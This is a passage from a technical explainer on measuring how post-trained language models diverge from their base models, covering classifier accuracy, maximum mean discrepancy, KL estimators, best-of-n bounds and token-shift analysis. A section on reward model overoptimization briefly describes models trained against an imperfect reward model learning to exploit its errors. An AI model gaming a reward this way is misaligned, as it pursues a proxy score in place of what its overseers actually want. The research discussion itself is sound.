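Total variation approaches 1 as responses get longer, so the best judge's accuracy approaches 100% even if the models differ only slightly at each token. In the three-answer example, the best judge's accuracy is 65% with one response and at least 97% with 50 independent responses, all from the same model. The 97% bound comes from the overlap between the two models, which is calculated by multiplying their probabilities for each answer, taking the square roots and adding them up. The overlap is 0.9446 for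 one response. It multiplies across independent responses, so for 50 it is 0.9446⁵⁰, or about 0.058, and the best judge's error is never more than half of that.

The table also shows this for the rearranged tuned model from the first section, which moved most of its probability to C and has twice the total variation from the base.

| Probabilities of A, B and C after tuning | Best accuracy, 1 response | Best accuracy, 50 responses | Responses needed for 90% |
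|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 65% | At least 97% | 15 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 80% | Over 99.999% | 4 |

With one response, the accuracies for the two changes are 15 points apart. With 50, they are at most 3 points apart, a difference an imperfect classifier could easily hide. Lengthening a real text has a similar effect, even though its words are not independent draws. In Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the length of the excerpt and began to level off beyond 256 tokens. An accuracy of 97% on long responses therefore shows that two models differ, but not that they differ about as much as another pair with 98%.

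JS divergence has the same problem, because it can't exceed ln 2. There are two practical remedies.

One way to keep accuracy well below 100% is to use short excerpts, such as 10 or 20 tokens. Their position matters because the opening of a response is often its most distinctive part. The classifier could identify the right chatbot or tuned model about half the time from the first token alone. A test on opening excerpts would therefore mostly measure how the tuned model begins its answers. Taking excerpts from several positions is more representative, though a difference in a later excerpt may only reflect an earlier difference in the same response.

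The second remedy is to measure how much text the classifier needs to reach a fixed accuracy. The last column of the table gives these amounts, and 15 and 4 are much easier to tell apart than 97% and 100%. This measure can keep separating larger changes until a single token is enough to reach the target accuracy, but it requires tests at several text lengths. It may also be undefined for a small change, if the classifier never reaches the target even with the longest responses available.

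The text length a classifier needs to reach a given accuracy is better for ranking changes of very different sizes. When the changes are similar in size, accuracy on short excerpts takes less work to measure. Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against length helps in either case, because readers can get both measures from it.

### How large a KL divergence can samples establish?

Accuracy gives a guaranteed lower bound on total variation from samples. A similar bound on KL divergence would be useful because KL divergence doesn't saturate, but *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that such a bound can't be large. Suppose we know a distribution P completely but have only N samples from another distribution Q. Any method that gives a high-confidence lower bound on KL(P ‖ Q), whatever P and Q are, will almost never give one above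 ln N.

The proof compares Q with a mixture that draws each sample from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that P gives it, so the KL divergence from P to the mixture is at most ln N, however far P is from Q. But a set of N samples from the mixture has at least a one in four chance of containing none from P, in which case it is distributed exactly like N samples from Q. A method that reported a divergence above ln N for samples from Q would therefore too often report one for samples from the mixture, where it would be wrong.

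*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the result still holds when both distributions are known only through samples, as in a classifier test. In practice the limit is severe. The natural log of 4,000 is 8.3, and the log of a million is only 13.8. If two models differed by 0.2 nats per token, a 200-token response would have a KL divergence of 40 nats, and guaranteeing a figure that high would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ responses.

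An estimate can still exceed ln N and may be accurate, but without further assumptions it comes with no guarantee. This limit applies to estimates made from samples alone. Someone who has both models can avoid it by computing the probability that each model gives to each response.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of text without training a classifier. It requires a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two texts are. For one prompt, with t and t′ standing for two responses from the tuned model and b and b′ for two from the base model:

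MMD² = average k(t, t′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(t, b)

If the models are identical, pairs from different models are as similar on average as pairs from the same model, so MMD² is zero. Suppose the kernel is 1 when two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. In the three-answer example, two responses from the tuned model match with probability 0.665, two from the base model with probability 0.38, and one from each with probability 0.455. So MMD² is 0.665 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.455 = 0.135. Gao and colleagues call this squared quantity the MMD, so their figures below are also squared values.

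Exact matching is a poor kernel for longer text, because a small sample may contain no two identical responses. Gao and colleagues got better results from counting the positions at which two responses have the same token. With an average of 10 responses for each of 25 prompts, this test had a median power of 77.4% across several alterations to five tuned models. The alterations were watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text, and storing the weights at lower precision. They also checked 31 commercial versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed detectably from the weights Meta had published.

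They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples, with a learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) of only one millionth. After 42 steps, a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia fragments.

MMD is also a distance, so it can rank models. Among 13 tuned models, those from the same family tended to be close together, whatever their size. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from the published model, about as far as Llama-3 8B was from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

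Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has no easily interpreted unit, and its value depends on the kernel. A kernel that compares tokens position by position is sensitive to any shift in the text. If a tuned model starts its answers with "Sure!" and otherwise writes what the base model would, few positions will match. This is a serious drawback when comparing a base model with an assistant. A different kernel could count two answers as similar whenever both pass or both fail an automatic check, but MMD would then measure only the difference in the models' success rates.

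Neither a classifier nor MMD is always more powerful. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested whether samples of machine learning papers came from different subfields. In five comparisons, a small neural network detected the difference every time, while the standard MMD test detected it between 88% and 100% of the time. But Cai and colleagues found MMD among the best tests on simulated data that differed only in their average. For language models, MMD is more practical when one only needs a yes or no, since 250 responses from each model may be enough. A classifier needs far more text but gives an accuracy that people can interpret.

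### Detecting a change does not make it large

How easily a test detects a change depends on the amount of data as well as on the change itself. With 1,000 test responses, an accuracy of 53% is weak evidence of a difference. With 10,000, the same accuracy is six standard deviations above chance, which random guessing would reach about once in a billion tries. The p-value is much smaller with the larger sample, but the minimum for total variation is 0.06 in both cases.

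A classifier can detect some differences that are unrelated to what a model was trained to do. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The three models scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks. A classifier correctly identified which of them had produced a text 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

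A classifier can also distinguish models fine-tuned on the same data. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained model on the same instruction data in three different orders, and a classifier identified the copy with 40.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. Another classifier, given only how often each token occurred, reached 39.9%, so the copies differed mainly in word frequencies. A classifier can therefore tell two models apart even when they haven't learned meaningfully different things.

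With a large enough sample, a classifier can beat 50% accuracy after almost any post-training, so that result is not very informative by itself. A better reference point is the accuracy at telling apart two tuned models that differ only in their random seed. If a classifier separates base from tuned 75% of the time and the two tuned models from each other 55% of the time, most of the difference between base and tuned is not due to the random seed. Few people have the resources to repeat a developer's post-training, but it is feasible for a small model with a public recipe.

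The size of a difference also doesn't reliably show how important it is. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with the gap in accuracy between versions of a model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs were far apart in MMD but had almost the same accuracy, often because both versions failed nearly every problem. In one such pair, one version wrote incorrect code and the other wrote streams of exclamation marks.

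### Testing one feature at a time

A classifier or an MMD test gives a single result for the whole text. A simpler method is to compute a few features of each response, such as its word count, and test each feature separately. *You've Changed*, by Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), does this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each model's responses that fall at or below every possible cut-off, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of the base model's responses and 30% of the tuned model's have at most 100 words, and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.40.

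Total variation covers every event, including a text having at most 100 words, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gives another lower bound on it, apart from sampling error. The total variation between the models is at least 0.40, and length alone accounts for that much.

Dima and colleagues tried the method on five older OpenAI models, with 22,000 invented reviews, news stories and tweets from each. They compared different models with each other, not a base model with its tuned version. One feature was perplexity, measured here as how improbable a text is under the small model GPT-2. The statistic for this feature was 0.365 between two successive OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Simple features such as the word count and the share of words longer than six letters also separated the models well, but the share of common verbs did not separate them reliably, even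 with the largest samples.

Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. With twelve independent features and a 5% significance level, there is a 46% chance that at least one looks significant when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature here would need a p-value below about 0.004. Fisher's method instead combines the evidence by adding up −2 ln p over the features and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per feature. Three features with p-values of 0.08 give a combined p-value of about 0.02, although none of them is significant alone. But Fisher's method assumes that the features are independent, and many linguistic features are correlated because they vary with text length.

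Feature tests can detect shifts that are hard to notice by reading. In one experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then another 3,000 with an added instruction to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The new reviews looked normal, but the average sentiment score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42. When the instruction used "brightest and happiest" instead, the score also fell, to 0.48.

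Changes confined to a few responses are harder to detect. To find the smallest detectable change, Dima and colleagues mixed text from the two successive OpenAI models in varying proportions. With 11,000 texts in each set, a test of word count detected a shift of 3% of the texts in 97% of trials but never detected a shift of 2%. When they tested all the features with a Bonferroni correction, they needed a shift of 4%. The unethical advice that Kempf and colleagues found appeared on 3.4% of prompts. Feature tests could miss a change that rare even with thousands of responses, unless one of the features measured it directly.

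## Estimating the KL divergence from the models' own probabilities

Someone who can run both models can compute the probability each gives to a response, which avoids the limit on KL estimates made from text alone. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but several easily overlooked choices can change the result by a large factor.

### What the calculation needs

*Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, describes the usual procedure. The researcher generates a response with the tuned model, then adds up the log probabilities that each model assigns to the response's tokens. The tuned model's total minus the base model's total is one estimate of the reverse KL, and averaging over many responses gives a better one.

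This method doesn't work with an online service that returns only text. The two models also need a common vocabulary, because they have to score the same tokens. A base model and its tuned version usually share one, but post-training may give a new role to a special token, such as the marker that ends the assistant's turn. If the base model gives that marker a probability of one in 100 million and the tuned model gives it a probability close to 1, this one token adds about 18 nats. Adding up each model's probabilities for all the ways of stopping, and treating them as one event, avoids the problem. According to the lecture, a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, so a surprising total is a reason to check which tokens it comes from.

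Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, and Amini and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is hard even for some much simpler language models. Ansari could compute exact probabilities for random numbers only because the prompt allowed just a few dozen answers. For ordinary text, researchers have to estimate the divergence from a sample of responses.

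### Three estimators

The plain Monte Carlo estimate is the procedure above. For a response y drawn from the tuned model, it is:

plain = ln p_tuned(y | x) − ln p_base(y | x)

This estimate's average over all possible responses is exactly the reverse KL, so it is unbiased. But a single draw can be negative, even though a KL divergence can't be. In the three-answer example, this happens whenever the tuned model answers B or C, which is 20% of the time. The average of ten draws is still negative about 12% of the time.

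Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described a way to reduce the noise by adding a control variate, a quantity whose average is already known and which tends to be high when the plain estimate is low:

with control variate = plain + α × (p_base(y | x) / p_tuned(y | x) − 1)

The part in brackets averages to zero over the tuned model's responses, because weighting each ratio by p_tuned and adding them up gives the base model's total probability, which is 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any α. Schulman set α to 1, which guarantees that no sampled response contributes a negative value.

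Amini and colleagues proposed a third estimator. At each position in a response, both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, not just the one that the tuned model happened to write. The KL divergence between those two next-token distributions is therefore easy to compute exactly, and adding it up over the response gives:

Rao–Blackwellized = Σₜ KL( p_tuned(· | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) )

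The name refers to a classical theorem on reducing variance by replacing a random quantity with its average. This estimator is unbiased, never negative, and never has a higher variance than the plain one. It also adds little computation, since a model already computes all the next-token probabilities to generate text.

The table applies all three to the toy example, treating each answer as a single token after which both models stop.

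| Response drawn | Probability (tuned) | Plain | Control variate, α = 1 | Rao–Blackwellized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.470 | 0.095 | 0.203 |
| B | 0.15 | −0.693 | 0.307 | 0.203 |
| C | 0.05 | −1.386 | 1.614 | 0.203 |
| Average | | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Variance of one draw | | 0.304 | 0.110 | 0 |

The control variate cuts the variance by almost two-thirds, so a standard error of 0.01 nats takes about 1,100 draws, compared with about 3,000 for the plain estimate. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is exact for a single token because there is only one context. For longer text it still varies, because later contexts depend on the sampled tokens.

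Schulman's post also covers a cruder estimator, half the square of the log ratio. Its variance is even lower (0.035 here), but it is biased. In this example it averages 0.172, about 15% too low, and taking more samples doesn't correct that.

### Why the control variate can fail on long text

With α = 1, the control variate reduces the variance of the estimate for one token but can greatly increase it for a whole response. The ten unrelated questions from the first section have a joint reverse KL of 2.03 nats. The ratio p_base / p_tuned for the whole sequence is the product of ten ratios, and is usually small but occasionally very large, up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Going from one question to all ten raises the variance of the plain estimate from 0.304 to 3.04, but raises the variance with the control variate from 0.110 to about 210.

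Applying the control variate to each token separately and adding the results avoids the giant product. In the ten-question example, this gives a variance of 1.10. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe this token-by-token version as the common practice in reinforcement learning software. They treat both it and the plain estimate as unbiased for the KL of the whole response, and note that the version with the control variate has lower variance. A report that mentions only "Schulman's estimator" therefore leaves out the important detail of whether the ratios were for tokens or for whole responses.

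Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on real text. They took a version of GPT-2, a small language model, that had been fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, and used DPO to make it write positive ones. They then gave the resulting model the first two to eight tokens of each of 512 reviews and generated 4,000 continuations per prompt. The table gives the average estimate and its standard deviation when each estimate uses one or ten continuations per prompt.

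| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate on whole responses, α = 1 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Control variate on whole responses, best α | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Schulman's choice of α made the estimate far noisier than using no control variate. Amini and colleagues say the noise came from rare responses, often negative reviews that were likely before the DPO training and very unlikely after it. They warn that the variance can be unbounded on some prompts, so taking four times as many samples can't be relied on to halve the error. The average estimate was also too low, which they attribute to numerical errors in computing extreme ratios.

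Choosing the best α removed the damage but gave no visible benefit, probably for the same reason as in the ten-question example. The best α there is only about 0.02 and lowers the variance by 3%, because a quantity that is nearly always small and occasionally huge carries little information about a typical response. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator roughly halved the variance, so it needs about half as many responses for the same precision. It is the best default for anyone who can get full next-token probabilities from both models. Anyone who can get log probabilities only for the tokens in the response can use either the plain estimate or the token-by-token control variate. Computing both is an easy check, since they should agree.

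### Choosing the direction

All of the estimators above measure reverse KL, using text from the tuned model. Forward KL requires new responses from the base model, with the two models' roles swapped in the formula. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function that computes Schulman's estimator, the result is unbiased only if the tokens came from the model whose log probabilities are entered as the sampling model's. With tokens from elsewhere, the function still returns a positive number that looks like a KL divergence. In the toy example, giving it the base model's answers by mistake produces an average of 0.462, while the reverse KL is 0.203 and the forward KL is 0.250.

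The two directions can differ far more than that. Suppose a tuned model keeps half of what the base model would write, in the same proportions, and almost never writes the other half. The outputs it keeps are about twice as probable as before, so reverse KL is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the tuned model gives the other half a total probability of one in a million, forward KL is about 6.2 nats.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found a gap of this kind while training the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B to solve mathematics problems. They trained it with RLVR until its score on a set of competition problems peaked, then continued training from that checkpoint while penalizing the reverse KL from it. After 100 more steps, they measured the divergence in both directions. A stronger penalty reduced the reverse KL drastically, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed disproportionately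 high.

Huang and colleagues infer that the model was concentrating on a few solution patterns and abandoning others that the checkpoint had used. The penalty for this is small because the remaining patterns were already probable, and some researchers blame such penalties for mode collapse. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 or less, the competition score eventually fell. A coefficient of 1 prevented the fall but also stopped the model from improving.

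These distances are measured from the peak checkpoint, not the base model, so they don't capture the whole effect of post-training. They do show that a low reverse KL is weak evidence that a model has kept its old range of responses, especially if training penalised reverse KL directly. Someone auditing such a model should also measure forward KL, which takes one more batch of text.

### Per token or per response

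The KL divergence for whole responses depends heavily on their length. Each position adds its own next-token KL, which can't be negative, so raising the limit on response length can't lower the true total. A total therefore needs a stated length limit, and totals measured at different limits aren't comparable.

Post-training often changes response length too. In Kempf and colleagues' model trained on risky financial advice, responses shrank from 496 to 68 tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, the total KL would fall from 49.6 to 6.8 nats. Reverse KL averages over the tuned model's own responses, so training that shortens them can lower the total even if the divergence per token stays the same.

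Dividing by length helps, but there are two ways to do it. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, another has 190, and each contributes 10 nats. Dividing the total of 20 nats by the 200 tokens gives 0.10 nats per token, with every token weighted equally. Averaging the two responses' separate rates gives 0.53 nats per token. This second method weights every response equally, so its result mostly reflects short responses.

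A per-token rate also doesn't show where in a response the change occurs. If a tuned model opens with a phrase that the base model would rarely use and then continues much as the base model would, the rate falls with every further token. The most informative report gives the total and the rate at a fixed length, and the average next-token KL at each position. The Rao–Blackwellized calculation produces these per-position averages with no extra computation.

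Units cause smaller mistakes, since papers don't always state whether their figures are in nats or bits.

### Truncated sampling

Top-p sampling can make reverse KL infinite as well as forward KL, and a small sample may hide this. With a top-p of 0.7, the base model in the toy example never answers C, but the tuned model, sampled without truncation, still does 5% of the time. Ten draws from the tuned model have a 60% chance of including no C, and the estimate is then finite and looks ordinary.

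Truncating only the tuned model keeps the reverse KL finite but changes its value. With a top-p of 0.9, the tuned model never answers C, and it answers A 84% of the time and B 16%. Its reverse KL from the full base model is then 0.338 nats, compared with 0.203 without truncation. If the software samples with truncation but reports the original log probabilities, the plain estimate averages 0.286 nats, which matches neither value.

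Another problem is that the control variate averages zero only if the tuned model can write everything that the base model can. In the earlier case, the tuned model answers A 80% of the time, B 20% and C never. The base model's probability of 0.20 for C never enters the calculation, so Schulman's estimator averages 0.095 when the reverse KL is 0.295, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

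Untruncated sampling avoids all of these problems. To measure the product as people use it, with truncation, the researcher has to apply the same truncation to the tuned model's log probabilities before scoring, and should leave the base model untruncated.

### How much is a nat? The best-of-n yardstick

A reverse KL of 2 nats means little on its own, but there is a helpful comparison. A best-of-n sampler draws n responses from a model and keeps the one that some scoring function rates highest. No weights change, and the KL of its output from the original model is at most:

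ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of n its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The log ratio of the two densities is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the best of n, ln u averages −1/n, so the log ratio averages ln n − (n − 1)/n. Averaging over single draws instead gives n − 1 − ln n for the forward KL. Mroueh (2024) derives this limit in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

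*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also proves that the selected response can beat an ordinary one on the same scoring function at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| n | Reverse KL, at most (nats) | Forward KL, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 94% |
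| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 99.9% |

A reverse KL under 2 nats can thus accompany a large improvement in whatever the scoring function measures. The forward KL grows much faster because best-of-n almost never keeps the worst-scoring responses.

The toy example is close to the first row. If A is the best answer and C the worst, the best of two draws from the base model is A 75% of the time, B 21% and C 4%, close to the tuned model's 80%, 15% and 5%. Matching the 6.76 nats in Amini and colleagues' experiment would require choosing the best of at least 2,300 responses, and matching the 40 nats in the earlier example of a 200-token response would require about 6 × 10¹⁷ responses. Nobody could produce a shift that large by selecting among the base model's responses, though much of it may consist of changes in wording that no one would care about.

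Many papers treated the reverse KL formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, the sampler gives the better answer every time, so its KL never exceeds ln 2, however large n is. For n = 16, the true value is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. The formula is accurate when the sampler is unlikely to draw the same response twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, or about 0.0005 nats when n = 16 and δ is one in a million. The formula therefore suits free-form paragraphs much better than multiple-choice answers.

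### KL as a budget for optimisation

Much of what researchers know about KL in language models comes from work on reward model overoptimization. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model trained too hard against it begins to exploit its errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how much real improvement training produces at each level of KL from the initial model.

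Human labels were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its "gold" scores counted as the truth, and its judgments on pairs of responses were the training data for smaller proxy reward models. The team then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model, these curves fit the results:

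best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and any further KL makes the model worse. The team chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Reinforcement learning had a far higher KL than best-of-n at the same gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. A tuned model with a higher KL than another has therefore not necessarily had more optimisation, unless both came from the same method.

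The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgments of which response was better as the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

How large the budget should be depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most:

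σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward across responses, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part limits the gain in average reward from n = 16, at 1.84 nats, to 1.92 standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the best of 16 draws is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The other part limits how good a response a given set of comparisons can identify, however large the KL budget is. The budget should therefore grow with the log of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

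Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. But ln M explained 99.0%, so this result barely distinguishes the two, although the square root's advantage was clearer with larger proxies. The logarithmic slowdown is well supported, since a straight line in M explained only 57%. The team selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a new one, so it is still unknown whether the same budget holds for reinforcement learning, which uses KL very differently.

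Huang and colleagues' results suggest that reward-model error can't be the only basis for a budget. RLVR has no learned reward model to exploit, yet their model still got worse on new problems while its training reward kept rising.

Most KL figures in this literature are measured from a model that had already been through SFT, and adding the KL of the earlier stage doesn't give the total KL from the base model. Suppose the toy base model first moves halfway to the tuned one, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.225 and 0.125, and then the rest of the way. The two steps have reverse KLs of 0.047 and 0.059 nats, which add up to 0.106, but the reverse KL between the tuned model and the base is 0.203 nats. A model can therefore end up far from its base even if the KL of every stage is small, and only a direct comparison of the two will show it. Whether that distance also predicts how much the model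 has forgotten is an empirical question.

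## Finding which tokens changed

The next-token KL at each position shows where in a response the tuned model departs from the base. Most studies find few departures, which has led some researchers to conclude that post-training is superficial.

### Replaying a response through the base model

The procedure requires next-token probabilities from both models.

1. The tuned model answers a prompt.
2. The base model receives the same prompt and the answer up to some position, and gives a probability to every possible next token.
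3. The researcher compares those probabilities with the tuned model's at the same position.
4. The comparison continues through every position in the answer.

The base model processes the finished answer in one pass, covering every position at once, without generating any text itself. This is much faster than generating an answer token by token. Both models should start from the same plain prompt so that the chat template doesn't add to the difference between them.

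Lin and colleagues, who devised the URIAL prompt, rank the vocabulary at each position by the base model's probabilities and look up the token that the tuned model produced. A position is unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

Ranks are easy to interpret but coarse. In the three-answer example, A is the most likely answer under both models, so the position counts as unshifted despite a total variation of 0.30. These categories also assume greedy decoding, which Lin and colleagues used. If we sampled answers from the toy base model at a temperature of 1 and compared the model with itself on them, half would count as marginal. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, avoid this by taking the difference between a token's ranks in the two models, which is zero when the models are identical.

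The alternative is to compute the JS divergence between the two next-token distributions. It includes every candidate token, so it doesn't depend on which one the tuned model happened to pick. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a position high-divergence if its JS divergence exceeds 0.1 nats. With only two candidate tokens, a rise in one token's probability from 28% to 72% is just enough to exceed this threshold. The toy example, at 0.054 nats, falls below it. Either method can therefore miss a noticeable change.

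### What chat tuning shifts

Lin and colleagues replayed answers to 1,000 prompts from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. They also examined two models trained with SFT alone, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and report that 5–7% of tokens were shifted across the three pairs.

Many of the shifted tokens, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the "1" that opens a numbered list, set the tone or layout of an answer. Others, such as "sorry" and "cannot", begin a refusal or a warning. Words that carry facts mostly did not shift. In one answer about dogs, "Chihuahua" and most of the details of the breed's weight and length were also the base model's top choices.

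The shifts also faded as the answers went on. The next-token KL fell, and soon after the fifth token the average base rank of the tuned model's choice was below 5. By the fiftieth token, the base model has 49 tokens of the tuned model's text in its prompt, and base models readily copy the style of their prompts. Lin and colleagues point out that the base model can complete the answer fluently once it has the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Replay can't distinguish a tuned model that has drifted back towards its base from a base model that has picked up the tuned model's style, so the fading doesn't establish that post-training mostly changes how answers begin.

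Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found in *NUDGING* that shifts tend to occur where the base model gives no token a high probability. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems. Where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, the chat model's most likely token was different more than 90% of the time. Positions where that probability was below 0.5 made up only 11% of the total but included over 80% of the shifted positions.

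### What reinforcement learning shifts

Meng and colleagues applied the same approach to RLVR, using JS divergence. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, which they compared with two tuned versions. The first, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each attempt at a problem against the model's other attempts. The second was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Each tuned model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the base model replayed them.

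The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, even though DAPO had no KL penalty. The missing penalty may help explain why DAPO's changes were spread over more positions.

These percentages come from distributions truncated at a top-p of 0.7, the setting used to generate the text. Truncation can hide a change. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the tuned model gives it 0.99, only that token remains in both truncated distributions, so the divergence is zero. Truncation can also exaggerate a change. In the toy example, it raises the JS divergence from 0.054 to 0.152 nats, past the 0.1 threshold. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 2025 competition using estimates of the full distributions, and the changes were still sparse.

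On average, divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied widely, with isolated spikes at any position. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), on training reasoning models, recommends dividing every response into 100 equal parts when plotting divergence by position across responses of different lengths, because the same token number can fall at very different stages of the reasoning. Counting tokens from the start is better for studying openings, because a five-token opening phrase fills five parts of a 100-token response but only half of one part of a 1,000-token response.

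A token's identity was a poor predictor of whether the divergence at its position was high. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but most occurrences of "the" had low divergence.

Even where the distributions differed most, the tuned models mainly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At high-divergence positions, the tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

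RLVR does not always produce this reordering. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLRT, which compares the model with a copy of itself that is given a correct solution. When the model solves a problem, RLRT gives extra credit to tokens that were less likely under the copy than under the model. At high-divergence positions, a GRPO model kept about 80% of the base model's leading candidates, while the RLRT model kept about half of the top 20. The RLRT model was also more than ten times as likely as the GRPO model to rank first a token that the base model had given a probability below 0.001. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, the RLRT model answered correctly in 27.9% of AIME 2024 attempts, compared with 19.8% for GRPO.

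### How SFT compares

Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with SFT, which changed far more positions than DAPO did. The divergence was again highest near the start of the response but stayed elevated throughout.

*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast using ranks. They turned programming problems into everyday word problems and trained models on them with either SFT or GRPO. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, 15.6% marginal and 5.5% shifted. After GRPO, the figures were 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.2%. The tokens that shifted under SFT included many words from task descriptions, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", while those that shifted under GRPO included "count", "sum" and "determined". All the starting models had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning, so these shares measure the change from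 one added stage of training, not the total change from a base model.

Huan and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics. Reinforcement learning shifted few tokens, notably logical words such as "But" and "So". Supervised fine-tuning shifted many more, including some unrelated to the problem.

In all three studies, the SFT models learned from text that another model had written, whereas the reinforcement learning models learned from their own outputs. Text from another model will contain more tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, whatever the training method. So these comparisons don't show how much of the difference is due to SFT itself and how much to the source of its examples.

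### Swapping tokens between the models

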